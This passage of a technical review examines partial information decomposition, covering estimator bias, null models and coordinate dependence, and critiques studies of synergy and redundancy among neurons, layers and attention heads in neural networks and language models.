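Of the BROJA atoms, only synergy depends on the full joint distribution, which has many more cells to fill than the two source-target tables. To see how much this matters, suppose two sources and a target are all independent, so the sources carry no information about the target. Each variable has 8 equally likely bins, and there are 1,000 samples.

Each single-source MI is too high by 7 × 7 / 2,000 = 0.025 nats, according to the plug-in bias formula. The pair of sources has 64 possible values, so the joint MI is too high by 63 × 7 / 2,000 = 0.22 nats. MMI therefore gives about 0.025 nats of redundancy and 0.20 nats of synergy, although the true values are zero.

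The choice of definition hardly helps. With these three MI values, any non-negative decomposition gives between 0.17 and 0.20 nats of synergy.

The false synergy comes from estimating what X₂ adds about Y once X₁ is known. This requires a separate table of X₂ against Y for each of the 8 values of X₁, and each table has only about 125 samples. The bias in each table is 49/250, or about 0.20 nats.

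With B bins per variable and N samples, the false redundancy under MMI is (B−1)²/(2N), and the false synergy is B times as large. Using fewer bins is the easiest way to reduce both.

| Bins per variable | False redundancy with 1,000 samples | False synergy with 1,000 samples | Samples needed to reduce false synergy to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.018 | 1,800 |
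| 8 | 0.0245 | 0.196 | 19,600 |

As in the earlier 32-bin example, the formula accounts for only part of the bias. With 8 bins, the average joint MI, calculated directly, is about 0.26 nats. Subtracting the formula's bias leaves more than 0.03 nats, nearly all of which counts as synergy. Shuffling the target among the prompts would reveal the problem, because the synergy would be just as high after shuffling.

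Gaussian fits have a milder version of this bias. If the two sources and the target each have d dimensions, then with N samples each single-source MI is too high by about d²/(2N) and the joint MI by twice that. MMI then gives equal amounts of false redundancy and false synergy, 0.05 nats each for d = 10 and N = 1,000.

For Gaussian data, the bias of the three MI values is known exactly, but correcting the BROJA decomposition also requires the bias of the union information, which is not known exactly. Venkatesh and colleagues assume that the union information is too high by the same percentage as the joint MI. If the joint MI is 2 nats and its bias is 0.2 nats, they lower the union information by 10%. They then adjust the result if any atom would otherwise be negative.

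Venkatesh and colleagues describe this correction as a heuristic. They tested it on simulated systems with 10 and 20 dimensions per variable, repeating each test on 100 random datasets. It brought the atoms close to their true values in most systems, even with small samples. It did less well when each source had only unique information, removing too much from the unique terms and too little from redundancy and synergy. Two attention heads that specialise in different things would probably be such a case.

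Their study of the mouse brain measured how much information two visual areas share about activity in a third, and found more redundancy when the image on a screen changed than when it stayed the same. They had far fewer recordings of changes, so leftover bias could have produced the difference. To check, they discarded recordings until both conditions had equal numbers, and the difference remained. Any comparison of conditions can use the same precaution.

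### Atoms change with the strength of the signal

Even with unlimited data, two pairs of units can have different atoms only because one pair's signal is noisier. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, give an example in which the target is the average of two correlated Gaussian sources plus noise. The sources have variance 20 and covariance 10, and the noise variance ranges from 1 to 100. The Gaussian formula and MMI give these values:

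| Noise variance | Total MI | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy as a share of total MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 26% |

The sources relate to the target in the same way in all three rows, yet synergy is larger than redundancy in the first row and smaller in the other two. Dividing each atom by the total MI doesn't fix this, because the atoms grow at different rates.

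Synergy often makes up a larger share of the information when the total MI is higher. Liardi and colleagues generated 10,000 random Gaussian systems with a total MI of 1 nat, and most of the information was unique. At 3 nats, synergy dominated. In the limit, if two continuous sources together determine a continuous target exactly but neither does so alone, the total MI and the synergy are both infinite. A logit difference that is an exact function of two units' activity would be such a target.

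Liardi and colleagues therefore compare each system with random systems that have the same total MI. The procedure, called NuMIT, has four steps:

1. Compute the total MI and the atoms of the real system.
2. Generate a random system. In the Gaussian case, draw the weights and covariance matrices at random, then adjust the noise until the total MI matches. Compute the atoms of this system.
3. Repeat step 2 many times.
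4. For each atom, report the share of random systems with a lower value.

A synergy score of 0.9 means the real system has more synergy than 90% of the random ones. In a test system whose two sources were almost identical, the redundancy score was close to 1 and the other scores were close to 0 at every noise level. Liardi and colleagues also applied NuMIT to recordings of brain activity in altered states of consciousness, and report that it gave consistent results across datasets and definitions of PID.

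The score depends on how the random systems are generated, and there is no obviously right way to draw a random pair of attention heads. The score also doesn't remove sampling bias. In the example with 8 bins, nearly 90% of the false information is synergy. Few random Gaussian systems with such a low total MI have such a large share of synergy, so the false synergy would probably get a very high score. Drawing 1,000 samples from each random system and running them through the same estimator would make the comparison fairer.

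This confound matters for comparisons between layers, heads or models. If synergy makes up a larger share of the information in middle layers than in early ones, the middle layers may combine their inputs differently, or the target may be less noisy there. The confound is less likely to explain the mouse result, because redundancy was higher after image changes even as a share of total MI, whereas in the Gaussian example a stronger signal makes that share smaller.

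### What to report with a synergy value

A synergy value is hard to interpret alone. A useful report would include:

- The definition of PID, the summary of each unit, the target and the estimator, including the number of bins or dimensions.
- The number of independent samples, and an error bar from non-overlapping subsets of the data.
- All three MI values, before and after any bias correction, and the entropy of the target if it is discrete.
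- The synergy that the same procedure finds in shuffled data and in an artificial exclusive-or with the same sample size.
- For comparisons, the total MI of each system, equal sample sizes, and a comparison with random systems of the same total MI.

The three MI values show how much the choice of definition can affect the synergy estimate. Suppose a researcher measures two heads on 20,000 prompts with 4 bins per variable. After correction, the heads have 0.10 and 0.07 nats of MI with the target, and the pair has 0.22. Non-negative definitions then allow between 0.05 and 0.12 nats of synergy, and MMI gives the highest value. The false synergy expected from sampling is about 0.001 nats. These heads therefore have some synergy under every non-negative definition, but another definition could give less than half the MMI value.

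## Measurements on neurons and layers

If a neuron's MI with the correct answer shows how much a network depends on that neuron, removing high-MI neurons should do more damage than removing others. Researchers have tested this and related predictions on image classifiers and on networks trained for simple artificial tasks. The networks tested have 10 to 500 neurons per layer, and none is a transformer.

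### Do neurons with high MI matter more?

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST) had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Those for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. Each result was an average over 50 networks, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

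They reduced each ReLU neuron to one bit, on or off, and computed three measures on images held out of training:

- The entropy of the bit.
- The MI between the bit and the image's class.
- Kullback–Leibler selectivity, which compares how often the neuron is on for one class with how often it is on overall. It is the KL divergence between the two distributions, for the class where this is largest.

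MI and selectivity can rank neurons differently. A neuron that is on only for the digit 3, which makes up about a tenth of the images, has 0.47 bits of MI with the class and a selectivity of 3.32 bits. A neuron that is on for five digits and off for the other five scores 1 bit on both measures.

Estimation is easy in this setting because the plug-in bias is only about 0.0004 nats with two neuron states, ten classes and 12,000 held-out digit images.

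Amjad and colleagues then set neurons to zero one after another, starting with those that scored either lowest or highest on a measure, and tracked the classification error on test images. They removed many neurons because removing a single one from an oversized network often changes almost nothing.

When all the neurons in a digit network were ranked together by MI, removing the low-MI neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was small with ordinary training but large with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Morcos and colleagues had already reported that neither MI nor class selectivity was a good guide to a neuron's importance.

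This happened because neurons in the second hidden layer mostly had higher MI than those in the first. Removing low-MI neurons therefore emptied the first layer, whose general features the second layer needed. Within a single layer, the relationship reversed. Removing high-MI neurons usually did more damage than random removal, and removing low-MI neurons did less. Amjad and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

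In ReLU networks, high-MI neurons mattered more than others in the same layer. The relationship was weak in networks with sigmoid activation functions or batch normalisation, and also in the second layer of the digit networks and the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks. The paper's explanation is redundancy in the digit networks and synergy in the CIFAR-10 networks, but the experiments measured neither directly.

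Some of the successful predictions may have been easy. A ReLU neuron that never switches on has zero entropy and therefore zero MI, and setting it to zero changes nothing. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of 250 neurons seemed to be active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. Checking which neurons ever switch on would probably have separated the two groups just as well.

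In the fourth hidden layer, about 250 high-ranking neurons had to be removed to destroy classification, but 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance. A ranking of single neurons misses this because each neuron can have high MI even if the network has plenty of others like it.

### Choosing groups instead of single neurons

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, trained 20 digit classifiers, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and an accuracy of at least 96%. For each layer, they computed the O-information of groups of neurons together with the class label. They tried all 38,760 possible groups of six, then built larger groups by adding one neuron at a time. They treated the group with the lowest O-information as the most synergistic and the one with the highest as the most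 redundant.

Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. This seems to contradict Amjad and colleagues' view that later layers are more redundant. Clauw and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits of pairwise MI. The two studies also measured different things, and the most synergistic group in a layer may be quite unlike a typical group.

To test how important the neurons were, they reset the most synergistic ones to their initial weights and retrained them with the remaining neurons frozen. They retrained because removing neurons gives later layers inputs unlike their training inputs, which can hurt accuracy even if the removed neurons were unimportant. The network lost the least accuracy when they reset and retrained the synergistic groups. Choosing neurons by either of two rankings of individual MI did about as well as choosing them at random.

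This doesn't overturn the within-layer result of Amjad and colleagues, because retraining tests which neurons can learn the task, not which ones the trained network was using. The synergistic groups may also have done better simply because they contain fewer duplicates. The top neurons in an MI ranking can be near-copies of one another, and a search for low O-information avoids such groups. Any method that avoids duplicates might do equally well.

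It is also unclear whether the chosen groups had synergy *about the digit*. O-information has no target, so the label is treated like any other variable in the group. Suppose two neurons carry independent fair bits, a third carries their exclusive-or, and the three together have no information about the digit. Their O-information is −1 bit with or without the label. The estimator may also be a problem. It uses ranks to transform each variable to a Gaussian, and if that includes the label, it treats a 3 as more similar to a 4 than to an 8.

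### Removing the most synergistic neurons

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) removed neurons in order of synergy without retraining. Their networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons and learned to output either the first of two input bits (COPY) or the exclusive-or of both (XOR). They trained 20 networks per condition.

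Proca, Rosas and colleagues took every pair of neurons in a layer as sources and the whole next layer as the target, then averaged each neuron's synergy over all its pairs. According to an earlier version of the paper (2022), they sorted activations into three bins, used MMI, and divided each atom by the pair's total MI.

Removing the most synergistic neurons reduced performance more than removing the least synergistic ones, especially in XOR networks. Dropout made networks more redundant and more robust. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half their neurons were gone, but XOR networks still failed quickly when they lost synergistic neurons.

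Proca and colleagues suggest that synergistic neurons may encode more information together, combine inputs, or be more vulnerable because damage to one affects what the others carry. Their use of MMI allows another explanation. Suppose one neuron copies the first input bit, another copies the second, and the next layer preserves both. For this system, called the two-bit copy, MMI gives 1 bit of synergy, while BROJA gives only unique information. An XOR network that relied on these two neurons would fail if it lost either one, even though neither neuron combines inputs.

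Their check with I_min cannot rule this out, because I_min gives the same atoms as MMI for the two-bit copy. A neuron that is always off also has zero MMI synergy with every other neuron, so the least synergistic neurons may include some that do nothing. Comparing the synergy ranking with rankings by MI and entropy would show whether synergy adds anything beyond those two measures.

### How the atoms change during learning

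The earliest of these studies, *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models* (Tax, Mediano and Shanahan, 2017), followed 100 restricted Boltzmann machines as they learned to classify digits. In this older type of network, each hidden neuron switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the input. Because the neurons are already binary and random, the analysis doesn't need to bin their values or add noise.

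Tax and colleagues sampled pairs of neurons from networks with 20 hidden neurons each. They used each pair as the sources and the digit as the target, and subtracted the average result from shuffled data. Early in training, most of a pair's information about the digit was redundant. Later, redundancy fell and unique information became the largest part, while synergy rose throughout. The main analysis used I_min, but BROJA gave the same pattern, so the shift doesn't depend on I_min's treatment of unique information.

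Other measurements fit the idea that neurons first learn similar things and then specialise. The average MI between two hidden neurons rose until partway through training, then fell almost to zero. About half the neurons also lost information about the digit in the later phase, even though the network kept improving. Tax and colleagues have no firm explanation for this loss, but suggest that those neurons may have come to rely more on synergy.

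They also trained networks with up to 500 hidden neurons. The error rate fell from about 20% with 20 neurons to about 5% with 500, but the average neuron had less MI with the digit in larger networks. For larger groups of neurons, synergy's share of the group's information peaked in larger networks. Measuring only pairs may therefore miss more of the synergy as networks grow, which is a concern when applying pairwise PID to language models.

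Proca and colleagues tested how the task affects synergy. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated 3D arena had to move forwards or backwards to find a reward, and the types of barrier around the agent encoded the input bits of an exclusive-or. Synergy rose when training moved from two bits to three (p < 0.01, 20 networks), although the agents never fully mastered the three-bit task. Lengthening the platform, so that the agent had to travel further to the reward, did not significantly increase synergy.

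Another experiment used recurrent networks, which carry hidden activity from one time step to the next. The networks compared the strength of two stimuli. Both stimuli arrived through one of two input channels, called modalities. In some tasks, the other modality also contained stimuli that the network had to ignore. Each network learned two tasks, either one after the other or mixed together, and the tasks used either the same modality or different ones.

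| Two tasks learned | One after the other | Mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Same modality | Similar accuracy and synergy | Similar accuracy and synergy |
| Different modalities | First task partly forgotten, lower synergy | Both tasks retained, higher synergy |

Under mixed training, synergy was higher for tasks with different modalities than for tasks with the same modality (p < 0.0001). Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports the flexible integration of several sources of information.

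But a network could also retain both tasks by using separate neurons for each modality. If the target layer reflects both modalities, MMI would again count part of those neurons' unique information as synergy. The networks that retained both tasks may also have had more total MI, and synergy's share often grows with total MI. Repeating the analysis with BROJA, and comparing each network with random systems of the same total MI, would help distinguish real integration from these possibilities.

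### Image and text in 26 vision-language models

Xiu and colleagues applied PID to much larger models, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, but their sources are the image and text inputs. Their results therefore describe how a model's answer depends on its inputs, but don't show which neurons or heads combine them. They used the BATCH estimator and substituted noise for a missing input, as described in the section on estimating the decomposition.

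Across 26 models from 11 families, most of the information about the answer was either synergy or unique to the text. Redundancy and information unique to the image were consistently small. Synergy's share was higher on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models hallucinate objects. It was lower on Reefknot, another hallucination test, and on PMC-VQA, which asks medical questions.

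The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models.

| Dataset | Synergy with accuracy | Text-only information with accuracy | Total MI with accuracy | Synergy with accuracy lost when the image is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Xiu and colleagues treat the last column as a validation of synergy by intervention, but the PID equations make a relationship of this kind likely. Synergy plus the image's unique information equals the total MI minus the text's MI, which is the information the image adds once the text is known. The image's unique information was small, so synergy was close to this whole amount. A model whose answers depend heavily on the image will usually lose more accuracy without it.

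The question format also partly explains the low unique information of images. Without the question, a photograph gives little indication of whether the answer is A or B, or yes or no. High synergy here can simply mean that the model used the image to answer the question.

InternVL and Qwen models fairly consistently had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text. Xiu and colleagues also compared three model sizes in each of five families on MMBench and POPE. Accuracy moved in the same direction as synergy's share in 8 of the 10 size increases, and in the same direction as the text's unique share in 5. In one exception to the synergy pattern, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-VL raised accuracy by 1.3 points while synergy's share fell by 6.3.

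The layer-by-layer analysis used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the residual vector at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. The sources are still the image and the text, but the target is now the answer from this early readout. Synergy usually appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often weakened near the end, and then rose sharply at the last layer. The text's unique information built up until the second-to-last layer and then dropped, except in InternVL3-2B, where it did not drop.

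This pattern is evidence of when the answer becomes readable through the final matrix, which may be later than when the model works it out. Xiu and colleagues left out two of the six models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, because the logit lens gave no meaningful intermediate answers for them. They also replaced low-scoring answers with a uniform distribution, which carries no information. If they did this at every layer, information could seem to emerge later than it does, at the point where the scores first pass the threshold.

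They also retrained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and measured four checkpoints in each of two training stages. Synergy and the text's unique information both stayed low in the first stage, which trains only the projector that connects the image encoder to the language model. Both rose in the second stage, which also trains the language model on visual instructions. Synergy rose more in the smaller model, and the text's unique information rose more in the larger one. With only two models, this difference may have little to do with size.

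### The atoms depend on the coordinates

Image and text inputs are already separate sources. Inside a model, a researcher has to choose how to divide the activity into sources, and that choice can completely change the atoms.

Let X₁, X₂ and a noise term be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and let the target be

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise.

Each source has ½ ln(3/2) = 0.20 nats of MI with Y, and the pair has ½ ln 3 = 0.55 nats. MMI gives 0.20 nats of redundancy and 0.35 nats of synergy. Addition is enough to produce this synergy, because when only one source is observed, the other acts as noise.

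Now describe the same activity by its normalised sum and difference:

A = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and D = (X₁ − X₂)/√2.

A and D are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, and Y = √2 A + noise. All 0.55 nats of information about Y are therefore unique to A, and D has none. Rotating the axes halfway gives intermediate values. BROJA agrees with MMI in every row because the target is a single number.

| Rotation from X₁ and X₂ | Redundancy | Unique to the better source | Synergy | Total |
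|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 22.5° | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 45° (sum and difference) | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

The total information stays constant because the rotation is invertible, but the atoms change because the rotation mixes the sources. The same thing happens with discrete variables. When the target is the exclusive-or of two source bits, the information about it is purely synergistic, but replacing one of the bits with the exclusive-or itself makes all the information unique to that source.

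Individual neurons are a justified choice of coordinates for studying which neurons a network depends on or which could be removed. The nonlinear function fixes their axes, but each neuron doesn't necessarily stand for a separate concept. The next layer takes weighted sums of neurons, so a later neuron that weights neurons X₁ and X₂ equally responds to A. The synergy between X₁ and X₂ is real, but a description in terms of A is simpler.

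The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such justification, because the stream has no privileged basis. If X₁ and X₂ are two coordinates in one model, A and D can be two coordinates in a rotated model that behaves identically. X₁ and X₂ have 0.35 nats of synergy about Y, while A and D have none. The synergy value therefore reflects the choice of axes rather than how the model computes Y.

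A direction in the residual stream can still be meaningful if something in the model defines it, such as a neuron's input weights or a logit difference. Rotating the stream rotates these directions too, so the activity along them and the PID atoms computed from it stay the same.

Directions that are not perpendicular cause a further problem. If the stream's coordinates are independent and have equal variance, the activities along two directions 60° apart have a correlation of 0.5, so the two sources overlap simply because of the angle between them. The same problem can affect features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. Those directions may not be perpendicular, and an autoencoder that learned different ones could give different atoms.

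Treating each attention head's whole output vector as one variable avoids having to choose axes. Rotating the residual stream changes the coordinates of every head's output but doesn't mix the outputs of different heads, so the partial information decomposition atoms between heads stay the same.

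## Synergy and redundancy between attention heads

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reported that language models develop a "synergistic core". They say that attention heads in the middle layers interact mostly through synergy, while heads in the early and late layers interact mostly through redundancy, and that the synergistic heads matter most for reasoning and learning. If they are right, researchers can use recorded activity to find the heads a model most depends on without first removing any.

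The method comes from neuroscience. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, decomposed the interactions between brain regions. They linked redundancy to sensory and motor processing and synergy to complex cognition, and found that human brains use synergy more than other primates' brains do. The language-model study, which shares three authors with the brain study, applies the method to attention heads instead of brain regions.

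### From generated text to a rank for each head

The procedure has five steps.

1. Give the model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, part-of-speech tagging, simple arithmetic, common sense, creative thinking and social situations.
2. Generate 100 tokens in response to each prompt. At every token, record the norm (length) of each head's output, so that each head has a series of 100 numbers per prompt.
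3. Apply ΦID to the two series of every pair of heads, treating successive tokens as successive times. Keep two of the 16 atoms, S→S (synergy that persists from one token to the next) and R→R (redundancy that persists).
4. Average each atom over tokens, prompts and all the pairs that include a given head. Each head now has one synergy value and one redundancy value.
5. Rank all the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, then subtract the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. The result is the head's synergy-redundancy rank.

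Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did this for models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they measured experts instead of heads. The experts are many small networks, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

In all of these models, the average rank was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again in the late layers. A repeat of the analysis on Pythia-1B, which has published checkpoints from throughout its training, tested whether training produces this inverted U. The pattern was absent at the earliest steps and formed gradually.

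They also built two networks of heads, one with links weighted by each pair's synergy and the other by each pair's redundancy. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning strong links gave short paths between most heads. The redundancy network had higher modularity, meaning it split more cleanly into separate groups. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in the brain.

### What a high rank can mean

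A difference of ranks hides the size of the effect. Take a model with three heads, where rank 3 is the highest:

| Head | Synergy, in nats | Redundancy, in nats | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.30 | 3 | 1 | +2 |

Head C has the highest synergy-redundancy rank, yet its redundancy is ten times its synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe the interactions of high-ranked heads as predominantly synergistic, but a high rank only means that a head has more synergy, or less redundancy, relative to the other heads. The differences between the synergy and redundancy rankings average exactly zero in any model, trained or not, because both rankings use the same numbers, so some heads always look synergistic and others redundant. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers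 also rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1, so a tiny difference between layers looks as large as a big one.

It is also unclear which redundancy measure produced the ranks. The methods section gives the formula for I_min, which sums over the possible values of the target. Norms are continuous, so they would normally have to be binned first, but the section describes no bins. Riedl and Rosas say that the study used MMI, and Rosas co-authored the original study. A follow-up, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), used a public ΦID implementation with the Gaussian formula and MMI, and labelled the MMI formula "I_min". The original study therefore more likely used MMI too. The main difficulty below applies to both measures, since both assign synergy to two independent bits that each persist.

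Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that a single number, the norm, cannot capture everything in a head's output. Their formula also takes the norm before applying the head's output matrix, which converts the head's internal vector into what it adds to the residual stream. Suppose a head's internal vector is sometimes (1, 0) and sometimes (0, 1), so its norm is always 1. Doubling the first coordinate and halving the matching weights in the output matrix leaves the model's function unchanged, but the norm is now sometimes 2 and sometimes 1. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore have different synergy between the same heads.

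### Synergy between heads that do not interact

The section on definitions showed that ΦID with MMI gives high persistent synergy to two unrelated units if each predicts its own future. The same happens when two heads respond partly to a shared signal.

Suppose the norm of each head is the sum of a shared component and a private one. All the components are Gaussian and equally persistent, and neither head affects the other. Let *a* be the MI between a head's norm and its own next value, and *x* the MI between its norm and the other head's next value. The two norms together have 2*a* nats of MI with their joint next state, and each norm alone has *a*. Solving the ΦID equations with MMI then gives

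S→S = 2*a* − *x* and R→R = *x*.

The table gives both atoms for different degrees of persistence and overlap.

| Correlation of each norm with its own next value | Correlation between the two norms | S→S, in nats | R→R, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

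Synergy exceeds redundancy in every row, although the heads never interact. Doubling the persistence increases synergy about sixfold, and making the heads more alike lowers it. In this setting, heads have a high synergy-redundancy rank when their norms change slowly and have little in common with the norms of other heads.

The inverted U could therefore arise without any integration of information if norms in the middle layers persist longer or overlap less than norms in other layers. Neither the original study nor the follow-up reports how persistent the norms are in each layer, so this remains only a possibility.

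The network results would also follow. Every persistent head has a strong synergy link to every other persistent head, related or not, so the synergy network has short paths and no separate groups. Redundancy requires a shared signal, so it links heads that respond to the same thing and splits the network into clusters. Because the brain study used the same two atoms and the same ranking, some of the similarity between brains and language models could come from the measure.

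Comparing the results with those from series paired across different prompts, as described earlier, would help settle this, because synergy that remains in those pairs doesn't come from interaction. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such comparison, although Riedl and Rosas's guidelines for this kind of analysis require a null model for ranks of single units.

Timing also makes it harder to interpret the atoms as interaction. When a model processes a token, the heads in layer 5 affect those in layer 10 within the same step. ΦID compares one token with the next, so it concerns a different kind of influence. Across tokens, a head can affect later layers directly, because their heads attend back to the earlier position. It can affect its own layer and earlier ones only through the choice of the next token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues note that time can be defined in several ways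 for a transformer, and they use generated tokens as the steps.

Short series add some noise to the MI estimates. A 100-token response contains 99 transitions, which are not independent of one another. Averaging over more prompts doesn't reduce the resulting bias in each estimate, and very small differences can change a ranking.

### Removing and retraining the high-ranked heads

These problems would matter little if the rank reliably identified the heads a model needs. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in three ways.

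They first removed heads one after another, starting with the highest synergy-redundancy rank, and compared the result with removal in random order. To measure the effect, they had the damaged model read the text that the intact model had written, computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each token, and averaged it over the response. Using the same text prevents one early difference from leading the models to write unrelated responses. In all four models they tested, removing high-ranked heads (or experts) first changed the probabilities more than the average of five random orders. In this test, they did not try removing the most redundant heads first.

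The next test added random Gaussian noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25% of heads, the most redundant heads or a random selection, and measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. In each chosen head, the noise went into the output weights and the query weights, which determine where the head attends. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant ones.

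In the last test they trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. They did this with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce worked solutions from the dataset OpenMathInstruct-2. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, which sampled eight answers to each problem and made the better ones more likely, and ran for 5,000 steps on the MATH training problems.

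| Comparison of accuracy on MATH | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic half against random half | Higher, Hedges' g about 1.4 | No significant difference |
| Synergistic half against redundant half | Higher, Hedges' g about 5.0 | No significant difference |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. With five runs per condition, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, so the evidence for an advantage over random heads is fairly weak. The advantage over redundant heads is far too large to be chance. But a large g can still mean a small gain in practice. If the spread between runs is half a percentage point, a g of 1.4 is a gain of less than one point.

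For each reinforcement-learning run, the researchers also reported the best of six checkpoints as measured on MATH itself. This raises scores in every condition, especially where they fluctuate most between checkpoints.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which needs synergy, while supervised fine-tuning promotes memorisation, which any part of the model can support. The experiment is compatible with this explanation, but the two kinds of training also used different data, which could account for the contrast instead. Moreover, a significant result in only one setting does not establish that the settings differ. Establishing that would require a direct test of whether the advantage is larger under reinforcement learning.

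### A follow-up with probes and layer interventions

Zhang and colleagues used the same two atoms on Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models, calling S→S a composition score and R→R a preservation score. These names are less suggestive of brains, but "composition" overstates what S→S measures, which is information available only from the pair of heads at one token and still available only from the pair at the next. If the heads held separate pieces of information at one token and that information was available only from the pair at the next, ΦID would put it in a different atom.

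Their recordings came from ten school maths problems in GSM8K, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. They subtracted the two scores instead of the ranks, which keeps the size of the difference but still counts unrelated heads as composition-oriented whenever their norms persist.

The location of the composition-oriented heads varied between models.

| Model | Where composition-oriented heads were most common |
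|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Early-to-middle layers |
| Qwen3-8B | Middle layers |
| Qwen3-14B | A broad range of early-to-middle layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intermediate layers, alternating with preservation-oriented heads |
| Gemma 3 12B | A broad and noisy range of inner layers |

Zhang and colleagues count all five as the same qualitative pattern because the heads were never most common in the outermost layers. This is a much weaker claim than that the heads form a core in the middle, and few profiles would contradict it.

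The profile also changed when they included the MLPs, which the original study left out. They represented each layer by a single series, the norm of either its MLP output or the sum of its MLP and attention outputs. With MLPs alone, the scores shifted gradually from preservation in the early layers towards composition in the later intermediate ones. With both outputs combined, composition peaked more sharply, in the intermediate-to-late middle layers. MLPs hold a large share of a transformer's parameters, so a map of attention heads alone may put the peak in the wrong place for the whole model.

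Their probes give better evidence that the middle layers do something distinctive. They wrote short sequences that follow a pattern such as ABBA, using two sets of words that don't overlap, so that "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share a pattern but no words. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier on one set to recognise the pattern from what the layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other set. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where a similar probe for the identity of the last visible word did worse. The output of these layers carries more information about the pattern and less about the particular words.

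They also found that the model's activity for the two sets of words was most alike in the middle layers. This result is less convincing because the test mixed patterns of three and four words, so some of the similarity could reflect length. The classifier test used only four-word patterns, so the classifier could not rely on length.

However, none of this evidence involves synergy. The probes would support the same conclusion about middle layers without any ΦID atoms.

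Zhang and colleagues also intervened on whole layers. They skipped a layer, either throughout or only while the model read the prompt, and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed. In another version, they left the model intact up to a later layer, subtracted the earlier layer's contribution from that layer's input, and recomputed only that layer. Removing middle layers or their contributions tended to cause the largest changes. However, removing a layer that adds a longer vector to the residual stream will usually cause a larger change, and the measure doesn't correct for this because it divides by the size of the later layer's output rather than the size of what was removed.

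Only their head ablation tests the score itself. They removed heads in three orders (most composition-oriented first, most preservation-oriented first, and random) and tracked accuracy on GSM8K. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell fastest when they removed composition-oriented heads first and slowest when they removed preservation-oriented heads first. In the other models, removing composition-oriented heads first consistently did more damage than the reverse order and typically more than random removal.

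### Depth as a rival explanation

High-ranked heads are mostly in the middle layers, so the damage from removing them could come from their position in the model rather than their synergy.

A small example shows how closely this would imitate the published results. Suppose a model has ten middle layers and ten outer layers, each with ten heads. Removing a head lowers accuracy by 0.3 points if it is in a middle layer and by 0.1 points if it is in an outer layer, regardless of its synergy. Of the 50 highest-ranked heads, 40 are in the middle layers, compared with only 10 of the 50 lowest-ranked.

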